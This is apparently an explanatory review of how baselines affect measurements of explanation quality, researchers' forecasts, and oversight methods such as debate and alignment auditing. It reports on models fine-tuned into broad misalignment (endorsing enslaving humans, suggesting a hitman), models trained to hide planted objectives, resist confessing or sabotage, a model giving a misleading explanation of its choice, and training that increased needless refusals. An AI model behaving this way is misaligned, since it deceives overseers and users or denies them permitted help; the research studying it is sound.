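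#### Hidden names and label leakage

ConSim tries to block the shortcut by replacing label names with placeholders such as "Class_0" and "Class_1". A simulator that sees no examples or explanations can then only guess. But an explanation can reveal which name each placeholder stands for, which lets the simulator go back to solving the task. Poché and colleagues call this *label leakage*.

They measured it with a control called classes-as-concepts, in which the explanation for each label is just the label's real name, such as "surgeon" for "Class_0". This translates the label but gives no information about how the classifier recognizes surgeons or when it makes mistakes.

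This control scored within 0.002 of the no-explanation baseline when the names were visible, but it beat every real concept method when they were hidden. Its average score was then 0.138 above the baseline and 0.022 above the best real method, which therefore gained about 0.116. Since the control gained more just by translating the labels, label leakage could account for the best real method's entire gain, though the score alone can't show whether it did.

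Removing the names from the explanations would not solve the problem. Words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry" also reveal which label means "dentist", and a good explanation of the classifier would probably contain them.

This leakage differs from the kind Hase and Bansal avoided in their forward test, because a concept can reveal what the labels mean rather than the output itself.

### Normalized gain

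A gain of five percentage points is more impressive when the baseline is 90% than when it is 50%, because less improvement was possible. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* takes this into account with a measure called normalized simulatability gain, or *normalized gain* for short. If $A_0$ is the accuracy without explanations and $A_1$ the accuracy with them,

$$\text{normalized gain} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

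An improvement from 70% to 80% gives a normalized gain of one third, and an improvement from 90% to 95% gives one half. The gain is 1 if explanations make every prediction correct, 0 if they don't change the accuracy, and negative if they lower it. The same drop in accuracy also gives a more negative value when the baseline is higher. A drop from 90% to 80% gives −1, but a drop from 60% to 50% gives only −0.25.

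#### Models that explain themselves

The paper applied this measure to 18 language models, including leading models of early 2026. Each model answered two-choice questions, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon quit, and explained its answers. Five simulators then predicted the model's answer for a similar case. In most datasets, the two cases differed in at most two features, such as the patient's age. The second case was a real entry in the same dataset, which avoided the odd combinations of features that artificial edits can produce.

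The simulators always saw the model's answer to the first question, as is usual in counterfactual simulation, so the gain measures how much the explanation helped beyond that answer.

Every model's explanations helped on average. These are the results for five of the models:

| Model | Without explanation | With explanation | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
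| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% |

Normalized gain measures how much the explanations helped with prediction. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, had the highest normalized gain of all 18 models, but Gemini 3 Flash was the easiest to predict, both with and without explanations.

The formula also assumes that perfect accuracy is possible, which isn't true for models that give different answers when asked the same question repeatedly. Even someone who knew such a model's most likely answer to every question would sometimes be wrong. The researchers estimated that this person would reach a normalized gain of 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The measured gains were almost equal, at 35.6% for Qwen and 34.9% for Gemma, but they were about 46% and 38% of the achievable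 gains.

The averages also include cases in which explanations made predictions worse. Across the seven datasets, the average normalized gain ranged from 6.0% for moral dilemmas about road accidents to 42.8% for diabetes, but for Gemma 3 12B, the gain on the moral dilemmas was −30.4%.

GPT-5.2 gave a misleading explanation in one of these dilemmas. It chose to let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

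The paper classifies an explanation as "highly misleading" if all five simulators make the wrong prediction after reading it. This happened in about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. But the simulators might have been wrong without the explanation too, so we can't tell how often explanations mislead without knowing how often all five are wrong when they don't see one.

#### How the simulator affects the gain

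Without explanations, the simulators predicted too often that the models would change their answers. When a model gave the same answer to both questions, the simulators wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases without explanations and in 12% to 20% with them.

Hong and Roth's volunteers had the opposite habit and often expected the same answer again. The questions were different, so the comparison isn't direct, but it suggests that simulators and people can start with different mistakes, and that explanations got some of their credit for correcting a mistake that people might not make.

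The gain also depended on which simulator read the explanations. Qwen3-32B improved from 65.0% to 76.9%, while Gemini 3 Flash improved from 79.4% to 84.2% on a smaller sample. Gemini 3 Flash was more accurate without explanations than Qwen3-32B was with them. The normalized gains also differed, at about 34% for Qwen3-32B and 23% for Gemini 3 Flash. But the five simulators largely agreed on which models gave the more helpful explanations.

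For the Qwen 3 models, the researchers also tried a baseline in which the simulators saw only the second question. The smallest model, Qwen 3 0.6B, then had the largest gain, although it had the smallest of all 18 under the usual baseline. It gave nearly the same answer to every question in a dataset, so seeing one example of its behavior made its other answers much easier to predict. The weaker baseline omitted that example, so the gain attributed to the explanation included the benefit of seeing it.

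### Do models know something special about themselves?

A sensible explanation of an answer might help a simulator whichever model wrote it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested this by replacing each model's explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. If models have privileged knowledge of how they decide, their own explanations should help the simulator more than the replacements do.

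The test used the three strongest models in each family. These are the normalized gains:

| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, simulators predicted a model's answers better from its own explanations than from another model's, and the difference was statistically significant. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 stressed the employee's short time at the company, while Claude also listed low pay, a junior position, age and education. The second question described an employee with more education and more years at the company, and the two models gave different answers. All five simulators predicted a model's answer correctly from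 its own explanation and incorrectly from the other model's.

On average, however, a model's own explanation helped only slightly more than another model's explanation of the same answer, which produced between 88% and 95% of the gain. Simulators were already right on about 70% of questions without explanations, so the remaining advantage is about half a percentage point to slightly more than one point of accuracy.

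*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* found a similar pattern with questions about short passages. Llama-3-8B's step-by-step reasoning raised the simulator's accuracy in predicting Llama's answer to another question about the same passage by 24.0 points. It raised accuracy in predicting other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points, about three-quarters as much. One piece of reasoning included the fact that the passage never mentioned an "Office of Eastern Medicine". This helped the simulator predict that the model would decline to say when the office was founded, but it is mainly a fact about the passage.

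The swap test provides evidence of some self-knowledge. Part of the advantage could come from models reading their own written reasoning before they explain an answer. The Gemma 3 models, which do not reason this way, had the smallest advantage, but it was still significant.

The test doesn't establish the paper's further conclusion that self-explanations contain information that can't be derived from a model's inputs and outputs. The replacement explanations came from models explaining their own answers, not from observers who had studied hundreds of the other model's answers. Such an observer might have noticed that GPT-5.2 gives a lot of weight to an employee's time at the company.

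### Training that raises the baseline

Normalized gain is easiest to interpret when the model stays the same and only the explanations change. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained a model to make its explanations and behavior agree, and found that this training can also make the behavior easier to predict without an explanation.

They asked Llama-3.1-8B to state a rule for each of several categories of request, such as privacy. They then trained it in different ways. *Explanation training* changed the rules to fit the model's behavior, and *behavior training* changed the behavior to fit the rules. To test the results, they had Gemini predict whether the model would refuse each of 400 borderline requests, with and without the relevant rule.

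The paper reports the baseline and the normalized gain. The accuracy with the rule follows from them, because $A_1 = A_0 + g(1-A_0)$, where $g$ is the normalized gain:

| Version of the model | Accuracy without rule | Normalized gain | Implied accuracy with rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 73.0% | −0.09 | 71% |
| After explanation training | 73.2% | 0.81 | 95% |
| After behavior training | 78.5% | −0.29 | 72% |

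Behavior training raised the baseline from 73.0% to 78.5%, though with only 400 requests, luck could explain some of this increase. In a comparison run, the researchers trained the model's behavior without any stated rules, and the baseline rose more, to 81.5%. The extra predictability therefore doesn't seem to come from the rules.

Pres and colleagues think the original rules were too vague to produce distinctive behavior. Training the model to follow them pushed it toward the generic caution that an outsider would expect from an AI system. On a standard safety test, the success rate of harmful requests fell from 15% to 0.5%. The model's compliance with harmless requests also fell, from 99% to 90%.

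After behavior training, the normalized gain fell from −0.09 to −0.29 because predictions made without the rules had improved. Predictions made with the rules were about as accurate as before, or slightly more so. Measured against the original baseline of 73.0%, the gain would have risen to about −0.03.

The higher baseline is an advantage for someone who only wants a predictable model. In the extreme case, a model that refuses every request is perfectly predictable without an explanation. Its normalized gain is undefined, because no improvement is possible and the formula divides by zero. A model that says it refuses everything, and does, would also satisfy the training goal of consistency, so the researchers penalized needless refusals during behavior training.

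Explanation training hardly changed the baseline, so its large gain reflects more informative rules. Some of these rules are odd, though. One rule, meant to describe how the model handles requests about AI identity and human control over AI, was that the model would not give instructions for hacking credit card systems or for suicide. The model then agreed to settle a family's argument about holiday plans and draft a message announcing the decision. The rule was useful for prediction because it suggested that the model would comply with anything less extreme, but it didn't describe a sensible policy for its category.

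The method also needs a model whose behavior varies. Qwen3-8B complied with nearly all of the training requests, so the training data contained little information about when it would refuse. Explanation training led to only limited gains for this model.

### Descriptions of activity inside a language model

Simulators can also test descriptions of a language model's units, such as its neurons. Usually, one language model reads passages that strongly activate a unit and writes a short description, such as "words about dogs". A simulator then reads the description and some new passages, and predicts how strongly the unit activates on each token. The score is usually the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Simulators make it possible to score as many descriptions as Bills and others produced.

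A simulator might do better than chance without a description, for instance by guessing that most units respond more to rare words than to "the", so a good score doesn't show how much the description contributed. Testing the simulator with no description, or with the description of a different unit, would measure this baseline. A similar problem arose with the hidden patches in photographs, where the pictures themselves revealed part of the answer.

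An accurate description also doesn't show that a unit has learned anything. In a network with random weights, the word "dog" is still always entered as the same list of numbers, and some units may respond strongly to it by chance. The description "responds to the word 'dog'" could predict their activations quite well. Descriptions of a trained network's units should therefore score higher than descriptions of a randomized network's units to meet the standard of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*.

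Other descriptions summarize a model's activity while it reads one passage. The main baseline for these descriptions is the passage itself. If a text is about the Eiffel Tower and the description says that the model is representing Paris, anyone who read the text could have guessed that. A fair control would give a second simulator the passage without the description and ask both simulators the same questions about the model. The description would deserve credit only for answers that the passage doesn't already suggest.

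Poché and colleagues also used descriptions of internal activity as their concepts, but scored them by how well they helped simulators predict the classifier's labels. In five of six comparisons, lists of the most strongly activating words scored higher than descriptions written by a language model. The lists aren't necessarily better accounts of the activity. The label names were hidden in three of the six comparisons, and a list that includes "Dentistry" may have scored well by revealing one of them.

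## Researchers' forecasts of experimental results

Experts did little better than chance at guessing which photographs strongly activate a vision unit, and frequent chatbot users predicted GPT-4o's choices no better than anyone else. Both tasks were about a finished model's response to one input. AI researchers spend more of their time on how a model will change if they train it on new data or alter the method, and they might have better intuitions about that.

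### Which of two ideas works better

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested forecasters on pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two methods of jailbreaking (getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse). The idea that did better on most of the paper's benchmarks counted as the winner. Forecasters read a summary of each idea, without the results, and picked the one they expected to win, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

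The researchers recruited 25 experts on language models, five for each of five topics, and 68% of them had published on their topic. The experts spent about nine minutes on each prediction. They competed against a version of GPT-4.1 that had extra training (fine-tuning) on 6,000 older pairs and a tool for finding related papers.

| Forecaster | Correct, out of 45 pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 22 | 48.9% |
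| Best expert on each topic, chosen afterward | 27 | 60.0% |
| Fine-tuned system | 29 | 64.4% |

With only 45 pairs, luck can move a score by about 15 percentage points in either direction. The experts may therefore have had some skill that the test missed, and the system's lead of seven pairs could also be luck.

Wen and colleagues picked the best expert on each topic using the same answers they were scoring, so the 60% in the second row is not evidence of skill. If five people each guessed at random on nine pairs, the best of them would get about 69% right on average.

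The experts didn't agree with each other much. Each expert's answer matched the majority of the five 75.1% of the time, but five people flipping coins would match their own majority 69% of the time, because each person's answer counts toward the majority. The experts did share at least one mistake, which was that they often favored the more mathematical idea when it was the worse one.

The experts judged only these pairs, which may have been unusually hard. Wen and colleagues call them "challenging", and their system was right on 77% of the full set of 1,585 pairs.

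The scoring was also stricter for models than for people. Each model judged every pair twice, with the order of the ideas swapped, and got credit only if it was right both times. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25%. GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning scored 51.9%, which the paper describes as no better than random guessing. But if it gave consistent answers on 80% of the pairs, for example, it would have been right on 65% of those.

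Fine-tuning may have taught the system to recognize winners by how papers describe them. To check, Wen and colleagues tested 289 superficial features, such as whether an idea sounds more specialized. On average, the system was right 81.3% of the time when the feature was more prominent in the winning idea and 68.5% of the time when it wasn't. These features seem to have helped, but they don't explain most of the system's accuracy. The system was right on 21 of 33 pairs that involved unpublished ideas, though random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve.

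### Forecasts by AI models

More recent language models can forecast the results of some experiments without special training. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had three models propose changes to programs for eight past machine-learning competitions. They asked for changes that would improve the score in half of the cases and worsen it in the other half. Five models then read each proposed change and its code and forecast the new score. The analysis covers 269 proposed changes.

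| Model | Direction right | $R^2$ | Forecast change per unit of actual change | Actual change per unit of forecast change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78% | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 72% | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.62 |

$R^2$ is 1 if forecasts and results lie on a straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Bansal and colleagues show that, under simple assumptions, the idea a model ranks highest will achieve a fraction $\sqrt{R^2}$ of the best idea's gain over an average idea. That fraction is about 70% for Opus 5.5, which is useful to someone who can run only one experiment. Some of this skill may come from recognizing which ideas were meant to make things worse, although many ideas had the opposite of the intended effect.

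Someone using a forecast needs to know how large the actual change is, on average, for a given forecast change. This ratio is $R^2$ divided by the value in the fourth column, and by this measure all five models overestimated the changes. For Opus 5.5 it is 0.80, so when the model forecast a change of one standard deviation, the actual change was about 0.8 on average. The paper concludes that every model underestimates the size of the changes, because the values in the fourth column are below 1. For an actual change of two standard deviations, for example, Opus 5.5 forecast only about 1.2. But comparing forecasts for a given actual change always makes a forecaster who can't foresee everything look too cautious.

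Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, compared language models with forecasts that need no knowledge of the experiment. They collected 682 real training runs and showed 11 models the first 20% of each run, with its settings, description and code. The models forecast the rest of the curve, and their skill score was

$$S = 1 - \frac{\text{typical error of the forecast}}{\text{typical error of repeating the last value}}$$

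On smooth curves from pretraining and fine-tuning, the best language model scored 0.66. A curve-fitting program that used only the numbers scored 0.62, so a forecaster could do nearly as well without understanding the experiment. On the noisier curves from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, the best language model scored 0.43 and the curve-fitting program scored 0.13. No method reliably predicted which runs would fail.

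Another of their tests is closer to how researchers judge a change of method. It compared runs that differed by a code change that took effect only after the first 20% of the run. Given a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 correctly ordered all 36 pairs of runs. Choosing whichever run was ahead at the 20% mark was right 46% of the time. The pairs all came from one set of related runs, so they are much weaker evidence than 36 separate experiments would be.

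Neither study tested human researchers, so the results don't show whether people would have done better or worse.

### The emergent misalignment survey

Few researchers seem to have expected the result reported in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans, and suggested that a user who was tired of her husband hire a hitman. On a set of selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. It did not appear to a similar degree when they trained on secure code, or on the same flawed code when the requests asked for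 the flaws.

Before announcing the finding in February 2025, the team surveyed researchers who didn't know about it. According to team member Owain Evans, quoted in the blog post *On Emergent Misalignment*, the respondents read a long list of possible experimental results, including the real ones, and judged how surprising each would be. They found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans. Evans later called this "a little survey" in the 80,000 Hours interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. Neither account gives the number of respondents or their ratings.

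Mixing the real results with other plausible ones was a good choice, because respondents couldn't tell which had happened. But seeing a result listed may have made it seem more plausible, so the survey could understate how unexpected the finding was.

But a rating of surprise doesn't measure how accurate someone's forecasts are. If a researcher gives each of 20 strange results a 5% chance and exactly one happens, that result will surprise them even though their forecasts were right on average. To judge the respondents' intuition, we would need to know whether they found the real results more surprising than the ones that didn't happen. Percentages would have been more useful than ratings, because we could have scored them with the squared penalty used for the predictions about ChatGPT's mathematics.

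### Why surprising results are overrepresented

If GPT-4o had only learned to write insecure code, there would have been little to publish. Researchers probably predict many such results correctly, but nobody records those predictions.

Suppose that researchers' forecasts are right for a fraction $a$ of all experiments. They publish every result that contradicts a forecast but only a fraction $s$ of those that match one. Among published results, the forecasts will be right for a fraction

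$$\frac{as}{as + (1-a)}$$

If researchers predict 90% of their results correctly, and publish every surprising result but only a fifth of the expected ones, they will have predicted 64% of the published results correctly. The figure would be even lower for the most talked-about papers.

Published results can also be easier to forecast, because papers that propose a method usually report that it beat the alternatives. Researchers tend to abandon methods that don't. A forecaster who can tell which of two ideas the paper proposed can therefore often guess which one did better, but this doesn't help with choosing between two experiments that nobody has run.

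A collection of cases chosen because they are surprising would also be an unfair test of researchers, because it would include only cases that researchers had failed to predict. It would still be a demanding test for software. *Training model to predict its own generalization* describes a tool for forecasting the effects of fine-tuning. Its developers hadn't yet tested it on "truly hard-to-predict cases" because they lacked a large enough collection.

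### Surprise after the fact

After hearing about emergent misalignment, many people said they had expected it. One user quoted in *On Emergent Misalignment* thought it "fairly straightforward" that training a model to undermine people's interests in one area would have broader effects. When Evans mentioned the survey, the user replied that he disagreed with the researchers who had been surprised. He may have been right about what he would have predicted, but nobody can check because he hadn't written down a prediction.

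Another user, Colin Fraser, said he had predicted the result and was still surprised. According to the blog post, he had predicted that interfering with some of a model's preferences would affect others in unpredictable ways. This was correct, but it would also have been correct if the model had become oddly cheerful or started refusing harmless requests.

Expert reviewers also disagreed about how surprising the work was. In the *Peer Review File* published with Betley and colleagues' article, one referee called the step from insecure code to hostility toward humans "very surprising". Another referee described it in a first report as "an unexpected generalisation effect". In the second round, the same referee wrote that "it isn't surprising that a narrow dataset can unlearn refusal", because earlier work had found a single internal pattern that controls whether models refuse requests.

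The researchers replied that their models usually still refused harmful requests but gave harmful answers to harmless ones, which the earlier work hadn't predicted. The reply is convincing, and it shows how easily people can think a known fact implies a new one once they know both.

Researchers who make a discovery have the opposite temptation, to overstate how surprising it was, because a surprising result makes a paper more important. The second referee complained that this paper's value seemed to rest entirely on its being a "surprise discovery". The survey is better evidence than either side's recollections because the respondents answered before they knew the result.

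An experiment could measure the distortion directly by telling one group of researchers the real result of a study and another group a false one, then asking each group how likely they would have thought that result beforehand. If both groups say they would have expected the result they were told, their answers are weak evidence of what they would have predicted.

### What a fair sample would look like

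A fair sample of experiments has to be chosen before anyone knows which will be interesting. A laboratory could take every fine-tuning run scheduled for the next three months, or a random selection of them, and write down the possible outcomes and the scoring rule in advance. Forecasters would give a probability for each outcome, and the laboratory would publish every forecast and result.

A forecaster's accuracy on Bansal and colleagues' set of ideas doesn't show how often the forecaster would be right in ordinary use, because researchers rarely try to make their programs worse. The balanced tests of classifiers don't show accuracy in ordinary use either.

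Chan, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, proposes a similar test for AI developers. A developer would see the results of some evaluations of a model and predict the results of others without running them, and a judge would score the predictions. In Chan's example, a developer who is right on about half of the yes/no questions understands the model poorly. As a better standard than chance, Chan suggests comparing the developer with a control group that knows only basic facts, such as the model's size and how much computing power went into its training.

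Researchers' forecasts about training should also be compared with simple rules, such as predicting that fine-tuning changes only the behavior it targets or that the new method beats the old one. A researcher has useful intuition only if their forecasts are more accurate than such rules. The emergent misalignment survey can't show whether its respondents' forecasts would have been more accurate over many experiments.

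The sample also has to be large. To measure accuracy to within five percentage points, researchers would need nearly 400 independent experiments, and Wen and colleagues' test had only 45 pairs. Experts spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each unpublished idea in that study, so 400 such ideas would take one person about 20 years of full-time work. Collecting forecasts for experiments that laboratories already plan to run would take far less work, since each forecast takes only a few minutes.

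## What overseers achieve without help

Someone who supervises an AI system while it works often has to predict its mistakes in time to prevent them, whereas a researcher can wait until an experiment ends to find out whether a forecast was wrong. For example, the safety driver in a self-driving car has to foresee a collision and take the wheel before it happens. A driver who takes over whenever there is any doubt will also prevent accidents, but the car will then do little of the driving.

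Overseers can draw on two kinds of knowledge, and each has its own baseline:

- *Knowledge of the question* is how often overseers can find the right answer themselves.
- *Expectation of the model* is how well they can predict what the model will do, including when it will fail.

A chemist who has never used a chatbot can check its chemistry but may not know when it tends to go wrong. Someone who knows no chemistry and has learned only that the chatbot is right 90% of the time can match that accuracy by accepting every answer, but can't tell which answers to reject. Only the second person's expectation of the model is a no-explanation baseline in the sense used so far. An experiment that measures only knowledge of the question can't show whether an oversight method taught people anything about the model.

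### Foreseeing a failed landing

In *Human control redressed*, Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023) had 119 students play lunar lander, a video game in which the player fires a spaceship's engines to set it down between two flags. After 30 practice rounds, the students watched recordings of 20 landings by an AI and 20 by a human. Each recording stopped after 50% to 75% of the landing, and the students predicted whether it would succeed. They earned money for correct predictions but got no feedback.

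Some students knew who was flying and others didn't. These are the percentages of correct predictions:

| | AI's successes | AI's failures | Human's successes | Human's failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator named | 61.6% | 54.2% | 69.8% | 65.9% |
| Operator hidden | 58.6% | 57.5% | 65.6% | 66.2% |

The researchers chose recordings in which each operator succeeded 60% of the time. At that success rate, the students predicted correctly about 59% of the time for the AI and 68% for the human when told which operator was in control. Predicting success every time would have been right 60% of the time, slightly better than the students did for the AI, though nobody had told them the success rate.

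A supervisor who predicted as accurately as the students and took over whenever they expected a failure would prevent about 4.3 of the AI's 8 failures and interrupt 4.6 of its 12 successful landings. With the human operator, the supervisor would prevent 5.3 failures and interrupt 3.6 successes.

Hiding the operator made no significant difference, so beliefs about AI prompted by the label can't explain the gap. Kandul and colleagues attribute it to the way the AI flew. It tended to leave the area between the flags and then slide back along the ground, whereas people often steady the ship in the center before they descend. The students may have assumed the AI shared their strategy and mistaken an odd approach for a bad one. But the AI's recordings may also have contained less information. If a ship that will slide into place looks the same halfway through as one that will stop short, nobody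 could predict the outcome well. Testing a group that had watched many of the AI's complete landings would help to separate these explanations.

The students didn't realize that they could predict the human operator better than the AI. When asked how many of their predictions had been right, they gave about the same number for both. That number was close to the truth for the AI and a little too low for the human, so on average they weren't overconfident about the AI.

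Students who landed the ship more often themselves predicted no better, but they thought they did. For each additional 10 percentage points of success in practice, students' estimates of their own predictive accuracy were about 2 points higher. Teaching supervisors to do a task might therefore make them more confident without improving their predictions. But this is only a correlation, and the average student landed 10.5% of the time, so the experiment included few skilled players.

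### Judging answers with an AI's advice

People who oversee a language model often have to decide whether its answer is right. If the question is too hard for them, other AI systems could help. In *debate*, which Irving and others proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer the experimenters assign, and that answer is wrong half the time.

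In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges questions about science-fiction stories that the judges couldn't read. The AI debaters could read and quote the stories, and software marked which quotations were genuine. Judges without help saw only the question and two possible answers.

Debate looked very effective in this experiment, but the judges knew little at the start because the experimenters had withheld the story. Part of the improvement must come from the quotations, which gave the judges some of the missing text. A 2024 study by Kenton and others also tested debates in which the debaters had no extra information. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that judges in those debates didn't consistently do better than judges who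 answered the question directly.

Two later studies used questions about the real world, so the judges could rely on what they already knew or believed. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people on claims about COVID-19. Carro and colleagues tested them on little-known scientific and technological developments. In this table, each pair of figures gives the judges' accuracy without help and with it:

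| Judges | What they had without help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Khan and colleagues) | Question and two answers, no story | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| Language models (Khan and colleagues) | The same | 48% → 54% | 48% → 76% |
| People with mainstream views (*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*) | A claim and their own beliefs | 63.4% → 55.9% | 64.2% → 71.1% |
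| People (Carro and colleagues) | Two statements and their own beliefs | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

The 41.3% in the last row is below chance because the researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft have never existed. A belief like that leads to wrong answers about more specific questions. Because of this arrangement, the figure is not an estimate of what the public knows.

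The debate group also started ten points below the group with a single adviser, so it had more room to improve. After help, the two groups were nine points apart. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, which are small enough that this gap could easily be due to chance. The paper also reports that the benefit of debate carried over to related questions, but the rise in accuracy there, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant.

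In the same study, language models acting as judges answered most questions correctly without debate, and debate had mixed effects on their accuracy. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could be due to chance.

#### What judges expect of the adviser

These unaided scores measure what the judges knew about the question, not how often they expected an AI to be right, although that expectation could explain some of the results. In ordinary use, people have good reason to think that a chatbot usually gives the answer its training favors, and that this answer is usually correct. In consultancy, the same trust leads to a wrong answer half the time. On the COVID-19 claims, the accuracy of judges with mainstream views fell from 65.5% to 52.6% when the adviser argued against their initial belief. These judges may have been gullible,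 or they may have trusted the adviser as they would reasonably trust a chatbot in ordinary use.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) used a baseline closer to ordinary use, called *open consultancy*, in which people consult an accurate model that the experimenters haven't assigned a side. In two studies with people, the added forms of assistance gave no overall advantage over this baseline. The paper notes that its authors knew of no published test in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern leading model.

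Open consultancy is a much harder baseline to beat. Suppose a person answers 60% of questions correctly alone and a model answers 90% correctly. A method that brings the pair to 85% adds 25 points to the person's score, but the person would have done better by accepting every answer the model gave. To improve on 90%, the method has to help the person recognize the model's mistakes.

The gap in ability between overseer and model also affects how well oversight works. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Engels and others that compared oversight in four games, including debate. Success rates fell in all four as the overseen system grew stronger.

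### Searching a model for a planted objective

Sometimes overseers don't know which question to ask. In an *auditing game*, researchers train a model to have a hidden objective or habit, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it.

In the best-known game, Marks and others (2025) trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents describing a fictional Oxford study of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The study listed 52 supposed biases of these programs, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and to hide that it was doing so.

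*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams that investigated the model found its objective. Four teams are too few to show which of their methods mattered, and people can't repeat the investigation once they know the answer. Later studies used AI agents as auditors because each run can start without that knowledge.

Anthropic's July 2025 paper *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that could chat with a model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent found the model's objective in 13% of runs, and in 42% when many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings. Anthropic called interpretability and the data search key to finding the objective.

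But the interpretability tool may partly have been another way to search the data. It was a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activations into patterns that people can label. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that agents succeeded when the autoencoder's training data included the documents about the fictional study, but failed when it did not.

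Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game with a different AI auditor and trained their tools only on general data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. Their own tool, which describes activations in sentences, helped agents find the root cause even when they couldn't search the training data, but it didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits they found. The researchers also added a clause to the grading program to credit evidence from inside the model, which they thought the earlier version undervalued. This change may have favored their tool.

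One comparison suggests that an auditor's expectations about the model matter as much as its tools. Agents that could search all of the training data did worse than agents that could search only the first part, which contained the documents about the fictional study. The agents seemed to assume that bad behavior comes from the later stages of training, so they searched mainly there when they could. When they had only the early data, they often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately, and the new tool did not help them further.

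#### Ordinary conversation as the baseline

Sheshadri and colleagues tested auditing tools on 56 models with 14 planted behaviors, such as flattering the user or deferring to users who are wrong. They had trained the models not to confess. An AI auditor investigated each model and submitted ten guesses, succeeding if any was right.

The auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time using only ordinary conversation. The best tool, which did not look inside the model, raised this to 58.0%. It used a second AI to write many opening passages, which the audited model then continued as plain text. When the auditor had to write the passages itself, it did no better than with conversation.

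The benefit of interpretability tools depended on how the researchers had planted the behavior. Five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents that described the behavior, with the milder training against confessing. They made almost no difference on models trained on example conversations, and they lowered success by three to four points on models with stronger training against confessing. Sparse autoencoders helped the auditor detect one model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1 of 16 with conversation, but the auditor detected it in 15 of 16 runs with each of two tools that needed no access to the model's internals.

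*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) found a similar ranking of methods for models trained to keep a secret, such as the user's gender. Tools that read the model's internal activity beat a baseline that used only its inputs and outputs. But the most successful methods wrote the start of the model's reply for it or had it write the user's next message.

These comparisons show what a tool adds to conversation, but not how much an auditor could have guessed before the conversation began. An auditor with ten guesses can include flattery, deference to users and other well-known faults of chatbots. Researchers could measure this baseline by asking some auditors for ten guesses before they talk to the model. The benefit of conversation would be the improvement over that baseline.

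A smaller exercise has the same gap. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an AI auditor identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. The saboteurs weren't trained to hide what they were doing, so an unaided person might have caught some of them too.

### Predicting the model with and without tools

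Two 2026 studies measured how well AI overseers can predict a particular model's behavior before using any tools. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small models to follow hidden rules when making yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Each rule used one to four of the ten facts in the input. An AI auditor saw ten of a model's decisions and then predicted others.

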